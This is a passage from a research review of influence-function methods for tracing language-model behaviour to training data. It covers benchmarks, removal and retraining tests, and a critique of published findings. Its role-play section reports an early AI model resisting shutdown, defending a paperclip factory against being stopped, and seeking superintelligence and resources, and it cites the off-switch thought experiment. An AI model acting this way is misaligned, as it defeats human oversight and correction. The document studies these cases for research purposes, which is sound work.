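Guessing would give 50% on the grammatical pairs, and the model trained without the separated sentences did no better than that on reflexives. Reflexives are therefore a good test case for the ranking, which did poorly on them, although smaller training sets gave better results.

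The factual results are harder to interpret because removing the supporting sentences changed answers in both directions. The Wikipedia model trained without them got 261 facts wrong that the full model had answered correctly. But its accuracy on the 3,221 facts fell by only 3.2 points, a net loss of about 103, so it must also have answered correctly roughly 158 facts that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to competition between answers. For example, if "Warsaw" disappears from the training data, it no longer competes with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. With so many answers changing in both directions, some of the 261 losses probably had little to do with the missing sentences, and no ranking could trace those facts to the sentences removed.

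These tests compared three methods. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical phenomena. TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients of the training sentences and the queries, did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. Gradient similarity, which uses no curvature, was consistently the weakest. All three methods used compressed gradients rescaled to unit length, so large gradients can't explain the gap, though they might in the 2023 comparison of EK-FAC with the raw dot product. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that curvature helps, though they come from a single training seed.

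Correcting the eigenvalues made almost no difference. In a side test with 500,000 sentences per phenomenon, EK-FAC averaged 56.1% and K-FAC 55.9%, and their scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.97. By contrast, plain K-FAC was the worst choice in the digit networks of Hong and colleagues. The results may differ because single sentences are short. Much of the correction's value in a language model should come from correlations between tokens, which can build up less in a sentence than in a 512-token sequence.

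Compression had a much larger effect on the ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues also tried the 2023 approach of keeping the training gradients uncompressed and approximating the query gradients at rank 32. Its scores had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from compressed gradients, yet its top-ten precision was within six points of the best method's. They used only 16 query pairs per phenomenon. Two methods can evidently find the right kind of sentence about equally often even when they rank individual sentences differently.

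Subtracting the influence on an incorrect answer is also useful in ordinary influence studies. For existential "there", wh-islands and facts, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave results similar to those with subtraction. For reflexives and negative polarity items the results differed, because much of the influence on a sentence concerns its other words. For the shutdown query, a researcher could subtract each sequence's influence on a reply that accepts the shutdown in similar language. Sequences that only make the model better at writing polite dialogue about experiments would then rank lower.

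### Invented facts and look-alike text

Invented facts remove most of the doubt that separated sentences leave about where a model learned something. Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) by fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on facts that exist nowhere else. In one task, documents describe an invented function, f2, that returns the invented value v2 for any input. The query is for the output of f2(67), in a format that none of these documents uses.

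The test used 50 such facts and varied the number of documents per fact, $N$. Recall is the share of a fact's $N$ documents that rank in the top $N$. A harder version added an equal number of distractors, each a single line that matches the query's format exactly but is about a different function.

| Documents per fact | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passes over each document | 200 | 40 | 20 | 7 | 4 |
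| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| EK-FAC with distractors | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BM25 with distractors | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that repetition makes sources harder to trace. However, they kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so a model trained with 50 documents per fact saw each document only four times, compared with 200 times for a model trained with one document per fact. The fall from 0.70 to 0.45 in the second row of the table could come from the repeated facts, the fewer passes over each document, or both.

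The benchmark may also count an accurate influence score as a failure if it ranks a distractor highly, because the benchmark defines the correct sources by what they state. For example, the distractor for f2 states that the output of another function, g2, is also v2. Another copy of that line could easily make the model more likely to write v2 after "The output of f2(67) is", even though the line contains no information about f2.

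Their version of EK-FAC also differs from the 2023 recipe. It scores only LoRA weights, uses almost no damping ($10^{-12}$), and estimates curvature from the real labels instead of labels drawn from the model. Real labels give misleadingly low curvature on memorised text, and these models had seen some documents 200 times.

### Changing the loss and the token weights

The most useful result from CATT concerns a choice that has nothing to do with curvature, layers or filtering. If a model predicts a token with probability $p$, the usual cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$. Yu and colleagues replaced it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, when computing the document gradients. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

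$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

Suppose a document states that f2 returns v2, and the trained model now predicts v2 there with probability 0.99. Cross-entropy multiplies that token's gradient by 0.01. For an incidental word that the model predicts with probability 0.2, the multiplier is 0.8, which is 80 times as large. The better the model has learned the fact, the less the token that taught it contributes to the document's gradient.

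They also changed how token scores combine into a document score, by averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document. The two changes together had a large effect on recall, averaged over the different numbers of documents:

| Task | EK-FAC, standard | EK-FAC, both changes | Dot product, standard | Dot product, both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented functions | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
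| Invented functions with distractors | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Invented sorting rules | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

On the function tasks, the improved dot product matches the improved EK-FAC, so using curvature no longer makes a visible difference. On the sorting rules, which send everyday objects to one of two queues according to their properties, EK-FAC still clearly outperforms the dot product.

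Part of the failure with distractors came from document length. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a real source about 250, and averaging over all tokens favours short texts. With the log-odds loss, EK-FAC's recall was 0.18 when the document score was the mean over tokens and 0.99 when it was the sum. This problem can affect studies that score whole documents or sentences, but not the 2023 study, which scored sequences of equal length. Rescaling gradients to unit length had a similar side effect in the factual tests of Sindlinger and colleagues.

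The drawback of the log-odds score is that it no longer estimates the effect of adding one more copy of a document. Cross-entropy correctly gives a low score to another copy of a fact the model already knows. But a reader who asks where the model learned the fact wants to know what would have happened without the document, which is a much larger change than adding a copy.

Yu and colleagues tested this by removing top-ranked documents from FTRACE-TREX, an existing fact-tracing benchmark, and retraining with eight seeds. At the largest removal, the drop in accuracy grew from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the dot product. Most of this increase came from changing the loss function, since keeping only the top ten tokens moved the result by at most six points. Curvature still mattered, as EK-FAC led the dot product by 23 points both before and after the changes, more than the 16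 points that either method gained from them.

Replacing the standard score with this one would be premature. Keeping ten tokens suits a document about f2 better than a story whose influence is spread over many phrases, and the sorting rules worked best with more than ten. Nobody can tune that number on a real query, because the right sources are unknown. But varying only the curvature and layers in an influence study could leave out a choice that changes the results more than either.

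### When a word search wins

BM25 beat every standard gradient method in CATT, and it found reflexives with 100% precision in the tests by Sindlinger and colleagues. Both results depend on how the researchers built the tests.

"The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ in one word, so subtracting one BM25 score from the other cancels the words they share and leaves a search for "himself". The test counts sentences with reflexives as correct. In CATT, the name f2 appears only in the documents about f2, so it identifies them even among distractors. The sorting rules can be identified in the same way, because they share distinctive property words with their queries.

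The same subtraction can hurt BM25. For the fact that Paris is in France, subtracting the version with "Germany" leaves a search for "France", which finds sentences about France even if they don't mention Paris. For this reason, BM25 did worse than the best influence method on facts. It improved substantially when it searched for the correct statement alone.

A better score for BM25 therefore shows that the query and its sources share rare words, as they do for the named facts that suit a lexical prefilter. It doesn't show that the model depends on the sentences BM25 selects, because testing that requires removing them from the training data and retraining the model.

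### Removing influential sentences

The grammar study *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* compared such removals directly, using five models with 67 million parameters. For each of its 15 phenomena, the researchers removed the 60,000 sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus) that they had identified as indirect evidence, meaning influential sentences that don't contain the phenomenon itself. They then retrained from the same starting weights on the remaining sentences in the same order, and tested the new model on sentence pairs not used in the ranking. In separate runs, they removed equally large sets of sentences that were either chosen by BM25 or chosen at random and matched for length and word frequency.

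Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing matched random ones for every phenomenon in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing the sentences BM25 selected. So these models depended more on sentences that a word search would rank much lower, even though a word search can find every reflexive.

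The effect was also specific to each phenomenon. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered its score by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's lowered it by 0.3. If the ranking had simply picked out well-written or informative sentences, scores should have fallen for all the phenomena.

For five phenomena, the researchers also removed 60,000 sentences that directly contain the phenomenon. This did less damage than removing the indirect evidence, possibly because they removed only a random sample of the direct examples. But the result is awkward for recovery tests, which would count the direct examples as correct and the sentences whose removal did more damage as mistakes.

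Some of the largest drops in accuracy involved phenomena that the models had barely learned. Accuracy on one type of question was only 31% before any removal, well below chance, so a further drop may reflect a shift in the model's preferences for the artificial test sentences more than a loss of grammatical knowledge. The study didn't test the gradient dot product, so it supports influence rankings without showing how much of their success comes from curvature. Because it removed 60,000 sentences at a time, it doesn't show whether the top ten are ranked correctly.

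### Removal and rewriting in fine-tuned models

Removal has worked much less well for the behaviour of fine-tuned assistants. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* used EK-FAC on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to find fine-tuning examples that affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the top or bottom 2.5% of the examples, or doubling their weight, had inconsistent effects that were no better than those for random examples and sometimes went in the wrong direction. The grammar study removed the same share of its data, so the size of the removal doesn't explain the difference.

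They then kept the selected prompts and rewrote the responses, either to decline or to answer. This moved the behaviour in the intended direction in all four models, and by much more than rewriting random examples did. They repeated the experiment with safety refusals on a 7-billion-parameter model. On one benchmark of harmful requests, where a higher score means safer behaviour, the results were:

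| Change to the examples | Most supportive by influence | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| Delete them | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Rewrite them to refuse | 0.880 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite them to comply | 0.334 | 0.346 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly taught refusal did less harm than deleting random ones. Rewriting them to refuse worked well, but when the new responses complied, random prompts did almost as much damage. (On another benchmark, HarmBench, the selected prompts did make a clear difference, with a score of 0.416 compared with 0.631 for random ones.)

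The researchers take this as evidence that influence scores identify examples with "behavioral leverage". That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than most influence studies make. Rewriting adds new training content to examples whose prompts resemble the target behaviour. Its success shows that the ranking found suitable prompts, but is little evidence of whether the original responses taught the model its behaviour. The formula predicts the effect of giving an example more or less weight, and it failed that test. Rewriting also tended to work at both ends of the ranking, so even the sign of the score was not very informative.

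The removals may have failed because fine-tuning often does not teach the behaviour in the first place. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on about 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked examples with EK-FAC, probes of the model's activations and a language model acting as judge. Removing the top 10% generally did no better than removing a random 10%, except for refusals. Most of the behaviours also appeared after training on coding problems alone, which suggests that the model already had them and that almost any assistant-style training brought them out.

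They had checked their methods on a planted source, which makes the failure more informative. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, which led the model to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Each method then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest:

| Removed by | Share of the removed examples that were risky advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
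|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC removed more of the risky examples than the activation method did, but left twice as many misaligned answers. With 800 answers per model, EK-FAC's lead over random removal is only about one standard error. In an earlier study by Paulo and colleagues, EK-FAC was worse than a classifier at recognising bad advice but at least as good at reducing the harm. The two studies disagree about EK-FAC, but in both, the method that recovered more of the known source did not reliably change the model more.

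### Agreement between methods

Any retraining takes too much compute for most influence studies, so researchers often check whether different methods agree instead. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models on five tasks and ranked 1,000 random documents for each combination. Methods often agreed when they used the same kind of information, but otherwise their rankings had little in common. They recommend choosing both methods from the same family when using a fast method to select candidates for a slower one. For an influence study, that would mean preselecting with compressed gradients instead of BM25.

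Some of the agreement between methods is weaker than it appears. Schoenegger and Roth found almost no correlation, on average, between the curvature-based ranking and the plain gradient rankings, yet they could use two documents' gradient scores to predict with high accuracy which one the curvature-based ranking would place higher. They suggest that methods can agree on individual comparisons without agreeing on the whole ranking.

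But a full ranking consists of such pairwise comparisons. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so if they agree on 75% of pairs, the correlation is 0.5. The test fitted a separate predictor for each query, and a predictor with a single score as input can only keep that score's order or reverse it. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero therefore suggests that the two rankings roughly matched for some queries and were roughly reversed for others. A reversed ranking would be useless as a filter because it would discard the documents that the slower method ranks highest.

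Agreement also can't establish accuracy. K-FAC and EK-FAC agreed almost perfectly on reflexives and both missed most of the known sources.

### A minimum test plan

Researchers studying a large model can combine these tests on a smaller model of the same family, where retraining is feasible. The results may not carry over exactly to the large model, but they can expose a procedure that fails even in easy conditions.

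Researchers can test a ranking by planting known sources in the training data. They can write documents for about 20 invented facts or habits, with ten documents for each, half using the query's wording and half expressing the same thing in different words. They should also train a second model without these documents to confirm that it fails the queries. The planted documents should go through the same filtering as all other text, and researchers should record how many reach the candidate pool and how many reach the top of the list. They should also include a few look-alike documents that share the query's format but not its content, and measure their effect by retraining instead of assuming it is zero.

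**Rank the same sample under a grid of settings.** Draw a million training sequences at random and score them with:

- cosine similarity, the gradient dot product, and EK-FAC at two damping values;
- MLP weights only, MLP and attention weights, and the middle third of the layers;
- the whole sample, and the 1% of it that BM25 would have kept.

This gives 24 rankings per query. The filtered rankings need no extra gradients, because every filtered sequence already has a score. Each ranking can be compared with the main one by counting the sequences that appear in both top 50s. A reader can then classify each top 50 blind, using the same categories as in the curvature check. If 40% of a list falls into one category, the standard error is about seven points, so small changes in the shares mean little. The log-odds loss and a different way of combining token scores are also worth testing, each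 as a single change from the main setting.

Researchers can test a ranking by retraining the model on four versions of the training data: the full set, the set without the top-ranked sequences, the set without an equal amount of random text matched for length, and the set without an equal amount of text chosen by BM25. They would use the same five seeds for each version and test the models on related queries that played no part in the ranking, along with some unrelated behaviours. At the grammar study's median of 23 hours per training run, these 20 runs would take about 460 GPU-hours. If the difference between two removals varies by three points from seed to seed, five seeds can reliably detect a gap of about four points.

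The ways in which a ranking fails point to different causes:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The model trained without the planted documents still passes | It can guess the answer or learned it elsewhere, so the control is invalid |
| Reworded sources rank highly in the full sample but are missing from the filtered one | The word filter excluded them |
| Reworded sources rank poorly even in the full sample, while those with matching words rank highly | The score itself favours shared words; check the layers and gradient scaling |
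| BM25 finds the planted sources and every gradient setting misses them | The loss or the token averaging may be hiding them, especially if the model has memorised them |
| The top 50 changes between settings but the category shares stay stable | Claims about the kind of text are safer than claims about particular passages |
| The category shares change with the layers or the pool | The conclusion depends on that choice |
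| Influence and BM25 removals do equal damage, and both do more than random removal | Shared words may be enough to find the text that matters |
| Influence removal does no more damage than random removal | The ranking is wrong, many other texts teach the same thing, or the model learned it in an earlier stage of training |
| Unrelated behaviours get worse too | The ranking selected generally useful text |

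When removing the top-ranked text reduces a behaviour no more than removing random text does, two more runs can narrow down the cause. If removing a much larger share of the top-ranked text reduces the behaviour, the model probably had many sources for it. If training only on unrelated text also produces the behaviour, as the coding problems did for Rosser and Lee, the researcher is probably searching the wrong stage of training.

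## Which published conclusions survive changes in these choices

We can assess the best-known influence results by asking which choice might have produced each conclusion, and whether anyone has reached it without influence scores. Nobody can check these results by pretraining a 52-billion-parameter model again without the text in question. The most important conclusions are four from Grosse and colleagues about how models generalise, and several from a later study about how models learn to solve simple mathematical problems.

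### Abstraction and model size

Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential text is more abstractly related to the query in larger models. Besides the shutdown query, they give several examples, shown here with influence scores in brackets:

| Query | Text shown for the 810-million-parameter model | Text shown for the 52-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to trade harmlessness for helpfulness | A comment on parody and misinformation containing "race to the bottom" (0.681) | An article on designing a cleaning robot's objectives so that it does no damage (0.126) |
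| A joke reply naming Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | A post about remixing a Nickelback song (2.570) | A spoof about Brexit borders on a Scottish island (0.096) |
| A word problem about selling clips | A court case about the clips on an elevator (0.411) | An explanation of the friendship paradox with worked sums (0.081) |
| A search algorithm with letters for variable names | Text repeating the letters A, B and C (0.149) | A Java program for binary search (0.015) |

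The researchers did not always show the top result. For the larger model, the friendship paradox ranked second and the Java program third. The texts ranked above them were a solved trigonometry problem and other code, so showing lower-ranked texts did not create the contrast between the models. For the joke query, the researchers describe all of the top 50 texts. The smaller model's texts all contained words such as "Nickelback" or "ball-in-a-cup", while the larger model's included political satire, fake news and parodies of public figures.

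A word filter can't explain the contrast, because these lists come from unfiltered scans. Curvature is harder to rule out, because the researchers compared EK-FAC with the PBRF only up to 810 million parameters and used an extra simplification for the largest model. But if the approximation gets worse with size, we would expect more unrelated text at the top of the large model's lists, not more text on the right theme.

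Errors in the small model's scores are a bigger worry. Taken literally, a score of 2.570 means that one more copy of a short post about Nickelback would make the whole joke reply 13 times as likely. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that a few rare tokens may have received far too much influence, which could have pushed thematically related text off the small model's lists. One could check this by seeing where the large model's top 50 rank when scored on the small model.

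The evidence that thematically related text influences the 52-billion-parameter model is therefore stronger than the evidence that it hardly influences the small one. Sindlinger and colleagues provide some further support using different choices. They scored all linear layers with compressed gradients, and found that the influential sentences for reflexives included more indirectly related constructions as they increased the training data. But their models were small, and they trained each one with a single seed.

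Later papers summarise the 2023 result in opposite ways. In their review of earlier work, Sindlinger and colleagues write that surface features, rather than meaning, drive the signal, although their limitations section says that more abstract structures appear at larger scale. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) write in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the result shows larger models rely on more abstractly related text. The 2023 paper supports both descriptions, but for different models and layers. Shared words dominate the lists of top texts for the 810-million-parameter model and for the outer layers of the 52-billion-parameter model, while shared themes dominate the larger model's overall lists, and especially those for its middle layers. The exception is simple factual queries, for which the top texts often contained the needed fact at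 every model size.

*Concept Influence* (2026) argues that using a single example as the query also biases the results towards text with similar wording. It instead measures influence on a direction in the model's internal representations that stands for a concept. If this method found stories about survival for the 810-million-parameter model too, the original contrast would be due more to how the small model responds to particular words than to a lack of abstraction.

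### English text and translated queries

To test whether influence crosses languages, Grosse and colleagues took each model's ten most influential English sequences for the shutdown query and for "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen". They translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and scored the same sequences again. The English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries in the 810-million-parameter model, but their influence grew steadily through the 6.4-, 22- and 52-billion-parameter models.

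A word filter would have made this result less likely, because an English story shares almost no words with a Korean query. The result is therefore good evidence that English text influences answers in other languages in the largest model.

The growth of cross-language influence with model size is less certain because each model had a different set of ten sequences. The small model's sequences for the shutdown query matched phrases such as "continue existing", so they were unlikely to influence a Korean translation. The large model's sequences matched the theme, which survives translation. The experiment may therefore largely repeat the finding about abstraction rather than show a separate effect of language. Scoring one fixed set of sequences on all four models would help distinguish these two explanations.

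Scoring the sequences on an unrelated Korean query would also help, because text with unusually large gradients can score highly for many queries. This control would show whether the influence depends on the query's meaning.

Ruis and colleagues give some independent examples in the other direction. For English factual questions, they found influential documents that stated the answer in another language, eight times for a 7-billion-parameter model and four times for a 35-billion-parameter one. A Portuguese news story about a climber gave the height of Mount Everest, and a French article named Brussels as Belgium's capital. They found these documents only when a keyword happened to match, so they warn against drawing conclusions from the larger model's lower count. The examples support the claim that influence crosses languages, but not that it grows with model size.

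### Word order

Grosse and colleagues noticed that for the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", influential texts nearly always mentioned the office before Washington's name. They tested this pattern with sentences they wrote, including some about Zorald Pfaff, the invented president of Astrobia.

The reversed sentence, "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", still had some influence on the completion "Zorald Pfaff". Removing the description of the office did not change that influence, so it evidently came from the name alone and not from its connection with the office. The researchers found the same pattern for an invented substance called gleem.

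Translation shows a similar effect. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, one training sequence of English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations scored 0.116. Reversing the order reduced the score to 0.030, and the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020. The paper describes the usual fall as at least tenfold, but the score in this example falls only about fourfold. If we subtract the Mandarin-only score from both, the part that depends on the English falls from 0.096 to 0.010, which is close to tenfold.

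As a possible mechanism, Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model processes words it has already read from the lower layers upwards, but uses its upper layers to predict the exact next word. Training on a sentence that starts with "George Washington" can update how the lower layers represent the name, but predicting the name requires the upper layers. If these layers share no weights, updating one set does not directly update the other.

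The candidate pool can't have caused the word-order result in Grosse and colleagues' 2023 study, because the researchers wrote the sentences and scored them directly. Layer choice could have exaggerated it, because the scores leave out embeddings. Some models use the same embedding table to read words and to predict them, and a reversed sentence could transfer knowledge through that table. Influence scores also describe only small changes around the final weights, so Grosse and colleagues allow that a full training run might teach a model to generalise across word orders.

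Evidence from actual training makes both explanations less likely for simple facts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they invented celebrities and gave each one a unique description, such as being the director of a made-up film. The name always came before the description in the training sentences for some celebrities, and always after it for others. This test measures what the model can answer after training, so it involves no curvature approximation, choice of layers to score or candidate pool.

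Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the failure persists after training on trillions of tokens. They also trained models on each text both forwards and with its word order reversed, keeping chosen units such as names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes part of the problem to the training objective. These papers and the constructed sentences make the word-order result the best supported of the four, at least for facts. The experiments provide no such support for the translation result.

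### Role-play as imitation or planning

The shutdown query is one of three in which an early AI assistant appeared to play a misaligned AI. In another, the assistant planned a paperclip factory and intended to defend it against attempts to stop production. In the third, it said it wanted to become superintelligent and gain resources.

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the shutdown results were mostly science fiction about lifelike AIs, often ones that want to survive. The results for the other two queries were almost entirely articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Grosse and colleagues found no near-copies of the assistant's sentences. They concluded that the model imitates, at a fairly abstract level, behaviour described in its training data.

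They also considered whether the replies came from planning. They argue that if the assistant had worked out that it needed to survive to reach a goal, one might expect influential texts about complex plans, and they saw none. But they acknowledge that if a model had learned to plan from a great many texts, no single text would necessarily rank highly. They call their results "weak evidence" against planning, and prefer imitation because it is the simpler explanation. In their list of main findings, they put this more strongly, writing that the results suggest imitation "rather than sophisticated planning".

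The weaker version of the conclusion is the right one, because the argument depends on not finding a certain kind of text in a small sample, and sampling loss damages that kind of evidence most. The top text for the "superintelligent" query also depends on which third of the layers one scores. The scores leave out attention weights, which could also contribute to planning.

The essay that ranked first for the middle third also shows why a text's theme is a poor guide to what a model learns from it. In the essay, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee if someone turns it off. The essay would be influential whether a model learned from it to repeat a familiar claim about AI or to reason from a goal to the steps it requires.

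A better test would compare two replies with the same theme and similar wording, where only one reply's steps form a workable plan. Subtracting one reply's influence scores from the other's would cancel much of the theme's contribution. If the remaining influence came from texts about logistics, strategy games or project management, the case for imitation alone would be weaker.

### Procedures and answers in mathematical questions

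Ruis and colleagues asked whether models answer mathematical questions by retrieving answers they have seen or by applying procedures. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, using 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions for each. Some of the mathematical questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. The others asked for two-step calculations such as (7 − 4) × 7 for one model and the solution of a linear equation for the other.

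They scored five million 512-token documents, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, drawn at random from each batch of the pretraining data. They fitted EK-FAC on 100,000 documents and scored only the MLP parameters. In an appendix, they add that they looked at the dense layers inside the attention blocks, which does not quite fit the main description. They took the query gradients from fine-tuned versions of the models, but the document gradients and the curvature from the base versions. This adds another approximation, because the standard formula evaluates all three at the same parameters.

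If a model applies a general procedure, the same documents should influence its answers to many questions that need that procedure. Ruis and colleagues therefore correlated the influence scores of all five million documents for each pair of questions. They also wrote control questions that resembled the mathematical ones but stated the answer, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average correlation was 0.32 among slope questions and 0.05 between slope questions and this control.

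The next table shows how many pairs of questions of the same type had a higher correlation than the highest one found with a different kind of question:

| Question type | Model size | Pairs above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 of 190 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7 billion | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 of 190 |
| Facts | 7 billion | 5 of 780 |
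| Facts | 35 billion | 0 of 780 |

Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial similarities mainly explain the correlations for linear equations, so they claim a shared procedure for only three of the four cases.

Sampling loss isn't a serious problem for this result, because a correlation over a random sample of five million documents should be close to the correlation over the whole corpus, unless a few extreme scores dominate it. Shared wording is more serious. Two slope questions with a correlation of 0.89 had completions that were identical apart from the numbers. When another pair of completions had the same answer but different line breaks, the correlation was 0.55. The control questions do not fully address this, because their completions lack most of the wording that the slope completions share.

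Scoring only the tokens that contain calculated numbers would be a stricter test. Ruis and colleagues noticed that the numbers hardly seemed to affect the correlations, and they suggest that attention might determine the numbers. If so, MLP-only scores could identify which documents taught the models to write out a slope calculation but miss much of what taught them to subtract.

The strongest positive evidence comes from documents that explain the method. Documents with equations or code for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions on the smaller model and for all 20 on the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line. Sampling can't have created these relevant documents; it can only have missed others.

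Ruis and colleagues looked for the answer to each question in its top 500 documents. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they found the answers to 55% of factual questions and 7.4% of mathematical ones. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the figures were 30% and zero. The 7.4% represents only two questions, which would be 5% of 40, so the percentage probably excludes some questions. They counted a mathematical answer as found even if separate documents supplied its steps.

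Answers can be missing from the top 500 because they do not matter or because the sample does not contain them. To distinguish these, the researchers searched more of the sample:

| Documents found | In the top 0.02% for the 7-billion-parameter model | In the top 0.02% for the 35-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a factual answer | 35 of 73 | 15 of 17 |
| Stating a step in a calculation | 9 of 43 | 4 of 7 |

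For the smaller model, documents with factual answers were clearly more likely to rank highly. For the larger model, the comparison depends on only seven documents with calculation steps, and a difference this large could easily arise by chance. The sample contained almost no answers to the slope and linear questions, so their absence from the larger model's lists is only weak evidence against retrieval. If the full corpus had a trillion tokens, the sample would cover 0.25% of it, and a document would need about 280 copies in the corpus to have an even chance of appearing in the sample.

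Documents with calculation steps can also score poorly even if the model learned from them. One more copy of "5 − 3 = 2", like one more copy of the opening of *Anna Karenina*, can hardly affect a model that already knows it. If the model were recalling well-known sums, the ranking would therefore show little sign of it.

One document does provide some evidence of a procedure. An order-of-operations worksheet containing 5 − 3 = 2 ranked in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. It was probably more useful for showing how to work through brackets than for that one subtraction.

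Ruis and colleagues accept that models might rely on rare documents that their sample missed, but consider this unlikely because the influential documents look relevant, the correlations are highly significant, and these correlations are mostly absent for the control questions. These are good reasons to think that documents about procedures matter. They provide much less evidence about whether rare documents with answers matter too, since a model could use both. The researchers describe their results as "evidence, and not proof".

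Documents from StackExchange and other code sources were strongly over-represented among the most influential texts for mathematical questions. But they were also over-represented among the texts that most reduced the probability of the completions, and among the influential texts for the control questions. Large gradients alone can't explain this, because the researchers divided each score by the size of the document's gradient. Curvature might explain it. If code uses directions in parameter space that most web text doesn't use, those directions have low curvature, and inverting the curvature matrix gives them extra weight, whether the document raises or lowers the probability of the completion.

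Training experiments give better support for the general idea that procedural data can help a model learn to reason. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that training models first on abstract data generated by simple procedures improved their later training on ordinary language, code or mathematics. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that particular kinds of procedural data improve particular algorithmic skills. These experiments do not show that Cohere's models learned to calculate slopes this way.

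Ruis and colleagues also tested whether influence scores identify data that affect accuracy. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then removed 2,000 and retrained. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 57% after random removal, 43% after removing the examples with the highest gradient dot products, and 38% after removing those that EK-FAC ranked highest. On a multiple-choice task, removing 2,500 of 10,000 examples gave 81%, 79% and 74% for the same three methods, in that order. These results support EK-FAC for large groups of fine-tuning examples, but the experiments did not test its ranking of individual pretraining documents.

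Comparing the two models gives reason for caution about such rankings. The models were trained on the same data, and the researchers used 36 of the same prompts for both. The two models' influence scores for the same prompt had an average correlation of 0.02. Even when both gave an identical answer about Belgium's capital, the correlation was only 0.19.

Ruis and colleagues take the disagreement between the two models' scores as a sign that the larger model relies on very different data. It could also come from noise, differences in training, or the coarser curvature approximation they used for the larger model. They noticed irrelevant documents more often in the larger model's lists, including a page about a 1946 lunar eclipse that ranked first for a question about slopes. Comparing two training runs of the same size would show how much of the disagreement comes from scale. Yet both models'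 lists contained documents that explain slopes, so the kind of text varied far less between models than the scores of individual documents did.

### The conclusions compared

In the table below, "tested" means someone varied the choice and the result held, or the study's design or a separate experiment makes the choice an unlikely cause of the result. "Vulnerable" means there is a specific way the choice could have produced or exaggerated the result. "Untested" means neither applies.

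| Conclusion | Curvature | Layers and parameters | Candidate pool | Support by another route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential text is more abstract in larger models | Vulnerable | Untested | Tested | None beyond other influence studies |
| English text influences Korean and Turkish queries in the 52-billion-parameter model | Untested | Untested | Tested | None beyond other influence studies |
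| That influence grows with model size | Untested | Untested | Vulnerable | None |
| Reversed facts have almost no influence | Tested | Tested | Tested | Strong, from the reversal curse |
| Reversed translations have much less influence | Untested | Untested | Tested | None |
| Role-play comes from imitation, not planning | Untested | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | None |
| The same documents influence many slope questions | Untested | Vulnerable | Tested | None |
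| Documents explaining slopes are highly influential | Untested | Untested | Tested | Indirect, from training on procedural data |
| Documents stating answers matter little for mathematical questions | Untested | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Indirect, from accuracy on new questions |
| Code is especially influential for mathematical questions | Vulnerable | Untested | Tested | Indirect, from training on procedural data |

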